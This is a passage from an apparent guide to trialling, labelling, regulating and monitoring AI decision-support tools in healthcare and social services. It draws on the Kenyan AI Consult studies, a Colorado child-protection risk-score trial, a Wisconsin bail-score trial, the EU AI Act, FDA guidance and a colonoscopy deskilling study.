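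*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied AI Consult, the LLM tool that checks clinicians' work in Kenya. Among clinicians who could see its alerts, the share of visits in which its first check found a serious problem fell from 45 to 35 percent during the study. These clinicians seem to have learned to avoid the mistakes it flagged. If the study had randomised patients, they would probably have treated patients without the tool differently too, making the two groups harder to compare.

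Randomising clinicians reduces this spillover but doesn't eliminate it. One clinician in the same study reported that better notes had "a ripple effect on non users of AI". Spillover makes the groups more alike, so a trial may underestimate the benefit of a useful tool.

### What to measure and log

A trial needs one main outcome, chosen before it starts, so that the researchers can't pick whichever result looks best. For the tablet, the main outcome could be death or lasting harm within 28 days, judged by doctors who don't know which nurses had the tablet. Process measures, such as whether the nurse referred the right children, help explain the result.

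Patients' own reports can be a misleading measure of the quality of care. In a later analysis of the Kenyan data, 7.9 percent of patients who received inappropriate medicines went elsewhere for more care, compared with 12.3 percent of those who received only appropriate ones. Some patients may have wanted an unnecessary antibiotic and left satisfied when they got it.

For every child, the tablet should log the readings, model version, score, colour and time. It should also log whether the nurse opened the message, what she planned before seeing it, and what she did afterwards. A missing entry can make a serious event impossible to interpret. During the first weeks of the 2025 study, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after AI Consult had issued several red alerts. The software did not yet record acknowledgements, so Korom and colleagues couldn't tell whether the clinician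 had seen the alerts.

Designers should also log the advice the tool generates for the control group, while hiding it from staff. AI Consult did this in what Penda called shadow mode, so researchers could compare how often serious problems remained in each group. Hiding the advice created an ethical problem. A young adult with chest pain in the control group died after the program generated red alerts that nobody at the clinic could see. Designers should decide before a trial whether any hidden alert is serious enough to show to staff, even though showing it would weaken the comparison.

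### AI Consult's three signals

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, which handle about 400,000 visits a year. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree, see most of the patients. AI Consult, a tool inside the electronic record, uses GPT-4o to check the record so far each time an officer finishes an important field, such as the diagnosis or medicines, and moves to another. It returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.

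| Signal | What it means | What the officer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Green tick | No concern | Nothing |
| Yellow ringing bell | Moderate concern | Nothing, but she can open the message |
| Red pop-up | Safety-critical concern | Read and acknowledge it before continuing |

After acknowledging a red signal, the officer can carry on with her plan unchanged. If she changes the record, the program checks it again, and the signal usually turns yellow or green.

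Penda arrived at this design after several failures. The first version gave advice only when officers clicked a button, which they did in about 60 percent of visits. Later, officers who saw no alert waited in case one was coming, so the developers added the green tick. In early tests, missing details in a patient's history triggered too many red alerts, so the developers relaxed that rule.

Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a case in which a yellow signal helped. Clinical officer Vyonne Njeri thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. A message about his fast heart rate led her to listen to his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. This case shows that the tool can help a patient, but a trial is needed to measure how often it does.

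### The 2025 study of 39,849 visits

Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025. After some randomised clinicians left, the study compared 57 who had the tool with 49 who didn't. Its headline total is 39,849 visits, although the two groups add up to 39,579.

The error rates come from a much smaller sample of 5,666 randomly chosen visits. A panel of 108 physicians rated the records without knowing which clinicians had used AI Consult. The main results start from 1 March, after clinicians had a month to get used to the tool.

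| Kind of error | Relative reduction with AI Consult | 95 percent range | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 32% | 22–41% | 11.3 |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 1–19% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 7–24% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 13% | 7–18% | 13.9 |

By these figures, raters found a treatment error in about 57 percent of visits without the tool and 49 percent with it. That is a large improvement for a tool that only comments on the record, but about half of the visits still had an error.

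The raters judged clinicians' notes, so more complete notes could improve the ratings even if care stayed the same. An officer who examines a child's chest but doesn't record the exam may appear to have made an error, and her rating improves if AI Consult reminds her to write it down. By the end of the study, a typical note had about 600 characters with AI Consult and 490 without it. Longer notes can't easily explain fewer wrong prescriptions, but they could account for part of the fall in history-taking errors. The raters also often disagreed about whether a record contained an error, and their agreement was only fair by the usual statistical measure.

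The study tested AI Consult together with a campaign to get clinicians to use it. In the first month, 35 to 40 percent of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red signal, and the reduction in treatment errors was only 4 percent, which could have been due to chance. Penda then appointed champions at each clinic, coached clinicians who ignored alerts and showed users how they compared with their colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red signal fell to 20 percent among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40 percent among the others. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) credits the campaign, the model and the design for the result. But the software also became faster and more reliable during this time, so the study can't show how much the coaching contributed.

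Of the study's 18 authors, 10 worked at Penda, which built AI Consult, 7 at OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, and 1 at Nairobi County. OpenAI also funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physician raters. The raters did not know which group they were rating, which limits the bias the companies' involvement could cause, but the results needed an independent test.

The study found no clear benefit for patients. About a week after the visit, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI group and 4.3 percent in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Fewer than 40 percent of the patients answered. Visits also took longer with AI Consult, a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

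### The 2026 randomised trial

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested AI Consult's effect on patient outcomes. They randomised 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics, 52 to work with the tool and 51 without it. They enrolled 9,691 patients between 22 April and 16 July 2025.

The trial was more independent than the 2025 study, but not completely. The Gates Foundation funded it and the health charity PATH sponsored it. Two of the researchers held stock options in Penda. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice, but had no role in the trial's design or analysis.

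The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. This included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and two physicians reviewed each possible failure without knowing whether the officer had used AI Consult.

| | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
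| Patients analysed | 4,654 | 4,693 |
| Treatment failures | 94 (2.0%) | 102 (2.2%) |
| Patients who died or went to hospital | 17 (0.4%) | 14 (0.3%) |

After adjustment for clinics and officers, the odds ratio for treatment failure was 0.77, with a 95 percent range from 0.55 to 1.08. A ratio below 1 favours AI Consult, but the range includes 1, so the trial doesn't show that the tool reduced treatment failure. The estimate amounts to 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

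The records did improve with AI Consult. In 2,000 reviewed visits, the odds that the panel would rate the diagnosis as more appropriate were 1.74 times as high, and the odds for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. But direct checks showed no clear difference in the correct use of antibiotics, the treatment of high blood pressure or the diagnosis of malnutrition. Some of these checks covered few patients, so they could have missed real improvements.

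The trial found no serious harm caused by AI Consult, but it was too small to rule out rare harms. The LLM cost about 4 US cents per patient, and antibiotic spending was about 15 cents lower with the tool. The median consultation took 11 minutes in both groups, so the longer visits of the 2025 study did not recur.

### When crude and adjusted results point in opposite directions

The crude failure rate was slightly higher with AI Consult, but the adjusted odds ratio suggests a benefit. Both can be correct if the two groups had different mixes of clinics. In this invented example, AI Consult reduces failures by a fifth at each of two clinics:

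| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with healthier patients | 20 of 2,000 (1.0%) | 10 of 1,250 (0.8%) |
| Clinic with sicker patients | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 56 of 1,750 (3.2%) |
| Both clinics | 60 of 3,000 (2.0%) | 66 of 3,000 (2.2%) |

The AI group does worse overall because more of its patients attended the clinic with sicker patients. An adjusted analysis compares patients within each clinic, and there the AI group does better. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

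The real groups were unevenly spread across clinics in this way. The Kawangware clinic contributed 24 patients to the control group and 329 to the AI group, while the Pipeline clinic contributed 585 and 90. But Agweyu and colleagues don't report failure rates by clinic and group, so readers can't confirm that this imbalance caused the reversal. Differences between officers could also have contributed. An officer who saw many patients and had many failures would strongly affect the crude rate but have less influence in the adjusted model.

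The adjusted figure is the better estimate because the researchers randomised officers who worked at different clinics, and the model accounts for this. But the result changes direction after adjustment, so it depends heavily on the model. Michigan Public reported the adjusted odds ratio as a "23% decrease" in treatment failures, which the raw counts don't show, though it added that the difference was not statistically significant.

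Designers can make such a reversal less likely by randomising half the staff within each clinic, as Penda did in 2025. They should also publish the results for each clinic so others can check the adjustment.

### Sound alerts that officers did not follow

The expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. It rated 494 as definitely safe and appropriate and 424 as mostly so (about 92 percent in total). It rated another 40 as neutral and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree.

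Officers fully followed the advice in only 195 of the 1,000 cases, followed part of it in 573, and followed none of it in 232. The panel considered the officer's response unjustified in 716 cases. In laboratory studies, people often followed wrong advice, but here under-reliance seems to have been the larger problem.

Some of the officers' reasons may have been good. In the 2025 study, an officer complained that the tool showed red signals for prescribing an injection even after the officer had recorded that the patient vomited everything. Others wanted the tool to suggest locally available medicines. Advice can also be appropriate but unimportant. Njeri told Michigan Public that she found the recommendations helpful about half the time but seldom wrong.

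Because full compliance was low, the trial measured the effect of having AI Consult available, not of following it. A health service needs to know the effect of availability, because it can install the tool but can't assume that staff will do what it advises. The researchers can't learn the effect of following the alerts by comparing patients whose officers followed them with patients whose officers didn't. Officers may be more likely to follow an alert when a patient looks very ill, which would make following it seem harmful.

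### How many patients a trial needs

Treatment failure was rare, so even a useful tool could prevent only a few failures. If p₁ is the failure rate without the tool and p₂ is the rate with it, the approximate number of patients needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5 percent, and 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect. For a fall from 2.0 to 1.5 percent:

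n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0148) ÷ 0.000025 = about 10,800

This assumes that patients are independent of each other. Patients of the same officer are not, because a careful officer has fewer failures than a careless one. Researchers allow for this by multiplying the sample by a design effect:

design effect = 1 + (patients per officer − 1) × ρ

Here ρ measures how similar outcomes are among one officer's patients. Agweyu and colleagues assumed a design effect of 1.5 with about 90 patients per officer, which implies that ρ is 0.0056.

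| Fall in treatment failure | Patients per group if independent | Both groups with a design effect of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% to 1.0% | 2,300 | 6,900 |
| 2.0% to 1.5% | 10,800 | 32,000 |
| 2.0% to 1.8% | 73,000 | 219,000 |

The researchers based their sample size on the first row and set a target of 9,000 patients, which allowed for losing contact with some of them. With that many, they could expect to detect a halving of treatment failure but not a fall of a quarter. Co-author Bilal Mateen told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

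Solving the problem would have required more officers, not just more patients per officer. With 300 patients per officer, the design effect would rise to about 2.7. Even with unlimited patients, 103 officers would provide no more information than about 18,000 independent patients, and detecting a fall from 2.0 to 1.5 percent takes 21,600.

Getting officers to act on good alerts could help a trial more than enrolling more patients. If acting on every red alert would lower treatment failure from 2.0 to 1.5 percent, but officers act on only one in five, the rate would fall only to 1.9 percent. Detecting that smaller drop would take about 300,000 patients per group instead of 10,800.

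Trials need far fewer patients to detect changes in process measures, because errors are common. By the same formula, detecting the 2025 study's fall in treatment errors from 57 to 49 percent takes about 600 independent visits per group. A trial can therefore show better treatment plans without showing better health. The better plans may also have made little difference to patients' health. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, co-author Alastair Denniston points out that many primary care patients have conditions that get better by themselves.

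Designers can run a trial with fewer patients where bad outcomes are more common. If treatment failed in 10 percent of patients, detecting a fall of a quarter, to 7.5 percent, would take about 2,000 independent patients per group. But the result would apply to sicker patients and might not carry over to an ordinary clinic.

### Deciding which families to investigate

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, tested a risk score for decisions about possible child abuse and neglect. In one Colorado county, teams of about five social workers review hotline calls and have minutes to decide whether to send an investigator. They investigate about 30 percent of reports.

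The tool predicts whether the authorities will place a child in foster care within two years, and shows the risk as a score from 1 to 20. It relies mostly on the family's history with the agency and doesn't use the new allegation, which the team hears in full. The score had an area under the curve of 0.76. As with the nurse's colours, the risk rose unevenly along the scale. A score of 15 meant a 14 percent chance of placement, and a score of 20 meant 48 percent. The screen showed these percentages, but the workers appear to have discussed only the score.

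The trial ran for 17 months from November 2020 and covered 4,681 children. The software showed the score during the team's discussion for a random half of households and showed no score for the rest. Each household stayed in its group if someone reported it again. Children had an average of 2.2 reports during the trial, so randomising each report separately would have exposed many control families to the tool.

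Workers recorded the score in at least 73 percent of the cases where they could see it. Children in the group with scores had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower, a small difference that only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.046).

The teams investigated more of the children who were later harmed and fewer of those in better health. The overall share of families investigated did not change, so a process measure that counted only investigations would not have shown this shift. The teams did not simply investigate the children with the highest scores. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers from searching through family history and let them concentrate on the new allegation.

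There are several reasons for caution:

- **Choice of outcomes:** The researchers had specified the six hospital measures in advance but not the way they combined them. They also had not pre-registered their most striking result, a 60 percent fall in the number of children with the most extreme harm.
- **Randomisation:** A coding error made the assignment of some children depend on how many siblings they had. The researchers adjusted for this, and the groups otherwise looked similar.
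- **Indirect measurement:** A child can go to hospital with an injury that has nothing to do with abuse, and much abuse never leads to a hospital visit.
- **Shared workers:** The same teams handled families with and without scores, so what they learned from the tool may have affected the control group.
- **Race:** Workers with the score investigated fewer low-scoring Black children, but only about 4 percent of the children in the trial were Black, too few for firm conclusions about their safety.

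The trial also had no group in which the score alone made the decisions, which would have been illegal and impractical. Grimon and Mills estimate that workers with the score did better than the score would have done by itself, but this estimate is based on statistical modelling, not random assignment.

### Risk scores at bail hearings

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, had a different result. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) tested the Public Safety Assessment, which US judges use when deciding whether to release someone after an arrest. It scores the risks of missing court and committing a new crime from 1 to 6, based on age and criminal history, and flags a raised risk of violent crime. A separate formula then recommends either releasing the person on a signed promise to return or requiring a cash payment.

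A court clerk numbered the cases in order of arrival. The judge received the scores and the recommendation for even-numbered cases and neither for odd-numbered ones. Prosecutors couldn't see the numbers in advance, so they couldn't steer cases into one group. The preliminary results cover 1,891 cases from the first year, each followed for 12 months.

| | No scores | Scores shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
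| Released on a signed promise | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Missed a court date | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| New crime | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| New violent crime | 5.2% | 6.3% |

The scores had little overall effect on decisions or on what happened afterwards. Changes in opposite directions could still have cancelled out, as the child protection trial shows. Imai and colleagues found some signs that the scores made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores, but this evidence is weak because only 400 of the cases involved women.

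It's harder to tell whether the decisions became better. A good decision releases people who would commit no crime and detains those who would commit one only if released. Like Jung and colleagues with their bail rule, Imai and colleagues had to estimate what detained people would have done if released, assuming that the judge knew nothing important beyond the recorded facts. But the judge also read a police account of the incident and sometimes heard about the person's job and family, so Imai and colleagues calculated how much their results would change if this assumption were wrong.

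Grimon and Mills object that the trial evaluated only one judge, so it can't show how others would respond. That judge also saw cases with and without scores, and could have carried habits from one kind of case to the other. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses data from the trial to simulate additional judges and examine how such an experiment's design affects its estimates. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) adds that the trial had no group of cases decided by the recommendation alone, which makes it harder to tell whether the algorithm would have done better without the judge.

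A later trial in Utah addressed the problem of missing information. According to *Triage Score* (2026), the researchers recorded everything the judges could see at each decision, which makes the comparison between released and detained people more believable. The designers of the nurse's tablet could similarly ask her to note what she saw and what the mother told her, along with the readings she entered.

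## Release, operating instructions and monitoring

Suppose a field trial shows that the tablet helps nurses refer the right children, and the health ministry wants it in 200 clinics. During the trial, researchers phoned families, replaced faulty sensors and answered nurses' questions. The researchers will be gone after release, so the designers have to assign those jobs to someone else and tell nurses what to do when the tablet fails.

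### What to settle before release

| Question | Decision for the tablet |
|---|---|
| Who may use it, and for which children? | Trained clinic nurses, for children aged 2 months to 5 years with a fever |
| Where does it fail? | It misses more infections in malnourished children, and cold fingers give false oxygen readings |
| What if it shows no colour or stops working? | Repeat the reading once, then use the paper guideline or phone the district doctor |
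| Who may overrule it? | The nurse may refer any child, but must phone the doctor before sending home a child with a red screen |
| What would suspend it? | Five or more severe infections among 300 children with green screens in a month |

Clinicians can misuse a sound model if it isn't clear which cases it is meant for. *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mingels, 2026) describes a tool for estimating the risk that breast cancer will return after curative treatment. Clinicians instead used it to choose the first treatment, which led to inadequate recommendations.

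The rule for overruling the tablet is stricter when the nurse wants to send a child home than when the nurse wants to refer one, because a missed infection does far more harm than an unnecessary referral. With the three-colour bands, 66 percent of children with a red screen have a severe infection, so the nurse will seldom be right to send one home.

About 0.6 percent of children with a green screen have a severe infection, so the ministry should expect to find about 2 infections if it follows up 300 of these children in a month. The suspension rule sets the threshold at 5. If the risk has not changed, there is only about a 3 percent chance of reaching that threshold in a given month. If the risk has risen to 2 percent, the point at which the nurse should examine a child again instead of sending him home, there is about a 70 percent chance of reaching the threshold in the first month and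 over a 90 percent chance within two months.

The ministry could suspend only the green screen, since false reassurance is the main danger. It should name the official who makes that decision, and that official shouldn't work for the company that sells the tablet.

### A one-page label for the nurse

In interviews, Mingels asked eight Dutch clinicians and eight people who develop or introduce medical AI what a label should contain. The participants also commented on three existing formats: Model Cards, which developers write for each other; Model Facts, a short summary for clinicians; and TRIPOD-AI, a checklist for research papers. They liked the first page of Model Facts best, but none of the three gave them everything they needed.

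The label below is for the invented tablet.

| Label text | Reason for including it |
|---|---|
| **Use for** children aged 2 months to 5 years with a fever. **Do not use for** younger babies. | The clinicians in Mingels's study wanted to compare their patient with the people in the training data, and to know who had been left out. |
| **Before you start:** If the child cannot drink, is hard to wake or has had a convulsion, send him to hospital now. | The nurse can see these signs herself, and no colour should change what she does. |
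| **Red:** Refer today. About 660 in 1,000 of these children have a severe infection. **Amber:** Examine again in two hours. About 60 in 1,000. **Green:** Send home with advice on when to return. About 6 in 1,000. | Physicians in earlier experiments reasoned better with counts than with percentages. Using the same denominator throughout makes the colours easy to compare. |
| **Green does not mean healthy.** It does not rule out an injury or an illness that starts later. | Automation bias seems strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal. |
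| **Malnourished child?** Examine again in two hours, even if the screen is green. | Developers told Mingels that warnings are often too vague. This one names the group and the action. |
| **No colour?** Warm the finger and try once more. Then use the paper guideline or phone the district doctor. | A missing result isn't reassuring, as the unusable photographs in the IDx-DR trial showed. |
| **You may refer any child, whatever the colour.** Phone the doctor before you send home a child with a red screen. | The nurse may notice something the tablet can't measure, such as a stiff neck. |
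| **Tested on** 1,000 children at 12 clinics in this district. Version 3, June 2026. | Clinicians asked how many patients the data covered and where they came from. |
| **Wrong advice?** Phone the clinic supervisor the same day. | The ministry needs to hear about failures, and nurses will see many of them first. |

The label leaves out the area under the curve (AUC). One clinician told Mingels that even a model with an AUC of 0.88 could have the wrong balance of sensitivity and specificity for a particular question. The clinicians wanted a short summary with more information on request, so nurses should be able to open such details on the tablet.

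The participants disagreed about stronger measures. Some developers wanted the software to block patients outside its scope, but some clinicians wanted to decide for themselves, because a fit 72-year-old may resemble a younger patient. The tablet should still block babies under two months, because the nurse cannot judge whether the model works for them. Pop-up warnings are a weaker choice, since clinicians expected their colleagues to tire of them.

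These interviews show what people want, which may differ from what they understand. All eight clinicians worked in specialised hospitals, and several knew little about AI. Mingels also cites a study by Frey and colleagues in which users did not understand the performance table in Model Facts. The designers should therefore give the draft to nurses and ask what they would do if, for example, the screen were green for a malnourished child.

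### Developers who followed the rules and still confused users

A rule that requires clear explanations may not produce them. In *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, Nahar, Omar and colleagues (2026) asked 194 graduate students, most with some experience in software or data science, to write explanations for an invented device that nurses or volunteers would use to screen eyes for diabetic retinopathy. Each student spent about eight hours on a general explanation, such as a handbook, and an explanation of one patient's result.

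In the first experiment, 124 students each received one of six versions of a policy. Some versions were one sentence long, and others were a detailed list of requirements. Some also gave a purpose, such as preserving people's dignity. These differences had little effect. Students often ignored parts of the policy and claimed to have followed it when they plainly had not.

In the second experiment, the other 70 students received the detailed policy and were graded on following it. Compliance rose for almost every requirement, but only 47 percent explained how to report misuse or harm. Across both experiments, only four patient explanations met the required reading level of a 13- or 14-year-old.

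Enforcement also did little to make the explanations suit their readers. The researchers judged that about 88 percent of the patient explanations in the first experiment and 86 percent in the second required knowledge of machine learning. Nearly all the patient explanations in the first experiment marked parts of the eye image, but almost half of those in the study didn't explain what the marked areas meant. One student printed a row of raw numbers showing how much each pixel had influenced the model.

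Enforcement did help with one problem. More of the handbooks in the second experiment explained how the device fitted into patients' care, probably because the students had to write about harms and how to report them.

One of the better patient explanations named the disease, described what it could do to the patient's sight and told him to see an eye specialist urgently. Like the tablet's label, it gave the result, its meaning and the next step.

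Nahar and colleagues judged the explanations themselves, so the study doesn't measure how many nurses or patients would have misunderstood them. The students also had no medical colleagues to consult, whereas a company's developers might. But the experiments are a good reason not to treat a completed checklist as proof that a label works. A regulator could ask for user test results instead.

### Legal duties in the European Union

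The EU's AI Act separates the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it in its work. For the tablet, these would be the manufacturer and the clinic or health ministry. Three articles matter most for high-risk systems:

- **Article 13** requires the provider to supply clear instructions covering the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks, input data and maintenance.
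- **Article 14** requires a design that people can oversee. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text as amended in July 2026, requires that overseers can understand the system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias.
- **Article 26** covers deployers. Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024) lists their duties, which include following the instructions, assigning competent people to oversee the system, monitoring it, and suspending it and informing others when it poses a risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, employers must also tell workers before using such a system at work.

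The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including in courts and in the triage of emergency patients. It postponed them to 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I, which include many medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date is generally covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

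The same regulation weakened a duty that already applied. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy, but now they only have to take measures to help them develop it.

General warnings about automation bias did little in the experiments that tested them, so awareness of the bias is weak protection. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act concentrates on providers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. In a clinic, having one nurse for 40 waiting children can cause over-reliance even if the manufacturer has explained the risk perfectly. For some systems that identify people by their faces or bodies, the Act goes further and usually requires two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

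The mother has less protection under Article 26. Someone who uses a system privately is not a deployer, so when she uses the program at home, no clinic has a duty to monitor it for her. The provider's duties still apply if the program is high-risk.

### United States rules for professionals and patients

In the United States, the main question is whether the software counts as a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, describes four conditions that software must meet to be exempt:

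1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests or patterns from sensors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms and test results.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing her judgment.
4. It lets her review the basis for its recommendation, so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software.

The FDA counts nurses as health professionals. It generally doesn't treat a single routine measurement, such as one oxygen reading, as a pattern, so the nurse's tablet might meet the first condition. But the tablet would probably fail the fourth, because the FDA excludes urgent decisions, reasoning that professionals have too little time to check the advice. The FDA regulates software that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours as a device, but it may not regulate software that predicts a patient's long-term risk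 of heart disease that way.

Software that advises patients or caregivers is a device even if it gives the same recommendation as a version for professionals. The mother's program would therefore be a device, although the FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements for some low-risk products.

This distinction makes sense when professionals can check the advice, but a licence doesn't guarantee that they can. In guidance that isn't legally binding, the FDA recommends plain-language information about the data, the tests and any missing inputs, with the most important details first. It says developers may need usability tests "in some cases", but Nahar and colleagues' results suggest that testing should be routine.

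The FDA's separate guidance, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), recommends that manufacturers test the final design under realistic conditions with at least 15 people from each distinct group of users, such as nurses or parents. The test covers critical tasks, those in which a mistake could cause serious harm.

Fifteen people are enough to find common mistakes but not rare ones. If 10 percent of nurses would misread the amber screen, there is a 79 percent chance that at least one of the 15 will misread it. If only 1 percent would, the chance is 14 percent. A nurse can complete every task correctly and still follow wrong advice, so the designers need to include some wrong colours in the tasks.

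### What to monitor

After release, the ministry should review a few measures each month. The figures below are for a clinic that sees 1,000 children a month.

| Measure | Expected result | What a change could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Severe infections by colour | 6 per 1,000 green, 59 amber, 662 red | The colours no longer match the risk |
| Red screens | 130 | More illness, a faulty sensor or a changed model |
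| Decisions against the advice, by colour | The rate seen in the field trial | Nurses have lost trust or stopped checking |
| Missing or unusual readings | The rate seen in the silent trial | Equipment or patients have changed |
| Screens with no colour | The rate seen in the silent trial | More children are outside the tool's scope |

The number of red screens would usually fall between about 109 and 151 by chance alone. If it jumps to 200, malaria may have become more common after the rains, or the clinic may have received new sensors that read too low. Either would also change the average oxygen reading, a change in inputs that engineers call input drift.

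Outcomes can help distinguish faulty sensors from a real rise in illness. If faulty sensors are causing the extra red screens, the clinic might still find 86 infections among the children with red screens, but the share of correct red screens would fall from 66 to 43 percent. If more children are ill, the number of infections should rise too. The ministry should test a sensor immediately in either case, because outcomes may take weeks to be known.

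The number of alerts matters even when they are correct. The rise from 130 to 200 would give the nurse about eight red screens a day instead of five, and the hospital might not have enough beds.

### Why the acceptance rate is not enough

An acceptance rate is easy to collect because the tablet already records the advice and the nurse's decision, but very different clinics can have the same rate. In this invented example, each clinic sees 1,000 children and either refers each child or sends them home, so a nurse who rejects wrong advice always makes the right decision.

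| | Clinic A | Clinic B | Clinic C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 880 | 810 | 800 |
| Correct advice rejected | 20 | 90 | 0 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 20 | 90 | 100 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 80 | 10 | 100 |
| Acceptance rate | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Correct decisions | 960 | 820 | 900 |

The nurse at Clinic A catches most of the tablet's mistakes. At Clinic B, the nurse mostly rejects good advice and would do better to follow the tablet every time. At Clinic C, the tablet is wrong twice as often as at the other two clinics, but the acceptance rate doesn't show this because the nurse catches half of its errors.

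A target of 95 percent acceptance would push the nurse at Clinic A to follow more wrong advice. The ministry should instead sample accepted and rejected advice for each colour and check the outcomes. If it can check only a few cases, it should start with infected children who went home, because those mistakes do the most harm.

### When advice changes the outcomes

A good warning can appear wrong because someone acted on it. Suppose 40 of 100 children with low oxygen would become gravely ill without prompt treatment. The tablet shows red for all 100, the nurse refers them, and only 8 become gravely ill. Anyone who counts only those 8 as correct warnings would conclude that the other 92 were false alarms.

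Retraining the model on those results would be dangerous. The retrained model would put such children's risk at 8 percent, below the 10 percent cut-point for referral, and start showing amber. The nurse would then keep them at the clinic, and some would become gravely ill without the treatment that had lowered their risk.

Advice can also look accurate because it helped cause the outcome it predicted. The child protection tool in Colorado predicts whether the authorities will place a child in foster care. If a high score leads to an investigation and the investigation leads to a placement, the prediction comes true partly because of the score. Grimon and Mills measured injuries treated in hospital, which the agency doesn't decide, so their trial largely avoided this problem.

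For the tablet, the hospital should test for infection when the child arrives, before treatment hides it, and record his treatment. Someone should still phone a sample of families after the tablet shows a green screen. The ministry could also hide the advice at a few clinics for comparison, but it would have to decide which alerts are too serious to hide, as in the Kenyan study.

### Retesting after an update

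An update can improve the average result and still harm some patients. Suppose the old model gives the right colour for 900 of 1,000 stored cases and the new one for 910. The new model may have corrected 40 old errors and introduced 30 new ones. If 6 of the new errors are green screens for children with severe infections, the designers should find out why before they release the update.

The stored cases should include rare dangers and errors that earlier versions made. They should also include cases from recent patients, because a model can score as well as before on old cases while becoming less suited to current ones. A short silent trial can then check the new version on live data. Designers who rely on another company's LLM need to repeat these tests when that company changes the model, even if their own design hasn't changed.

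An update can make the nurse's experience out of date too. If she has learned that the tablet misses infections in malnourished children, and the new version instead misses them in children with asthma, she will check the wrong group. The designers should revise the label and tell her what has changed. They should do the same after small repairs such as recalibration, which can change the colour the tablet shows for a child.

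### Losing skills

The nurse may get worse at assessing children herself if she uses the tablet every day. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) compared examinations done without AI before and after four Polish centres began using AI routinely. According to The Decoder, the study covered 1,443 examinations without AI, performed by 19 experienced doctors.

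The doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 22.4 percent of patients, down from 28.4 percent. HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall. After the researchers accounted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 percent lower. The Hospitalist reports that each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the result.

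The study was observational, however, so the AI may not have caused the whole fall. Workloads or patients could have changed at the same time in ways that age and sex don't capture. If fewer of the later patients had adenomas, the detection rate would have dropped even without any loss of skill. The study also covered only one AI system and a small group of very experienced doctors, and the results may differ for trainees.

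Even if the AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have searched less carefully because they had become used to prompts, rather than lost the ability to recognise an adenoma. Rogelberg (2025) reports that Romańczyk suspected over-reliance was part of the cause. A reminder that the AI is off may be enough for doctors who have become less attentive, but those who have lost the skill need training.

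Other evidence is mixed. Students who had practised with a basic GPT-4 tutor did worse when they later worked without it. But in the 2025 Kenyan study, AI Consult's first check found fewer serious problems as the clinicians gained experience with the tool, which suggests they had learned from its warnings. The colonoscopy system marks growths as the doctor works, while AI Consult comments after the clinician enters something. This difference may affect learning, but no study described here has tested it directly.

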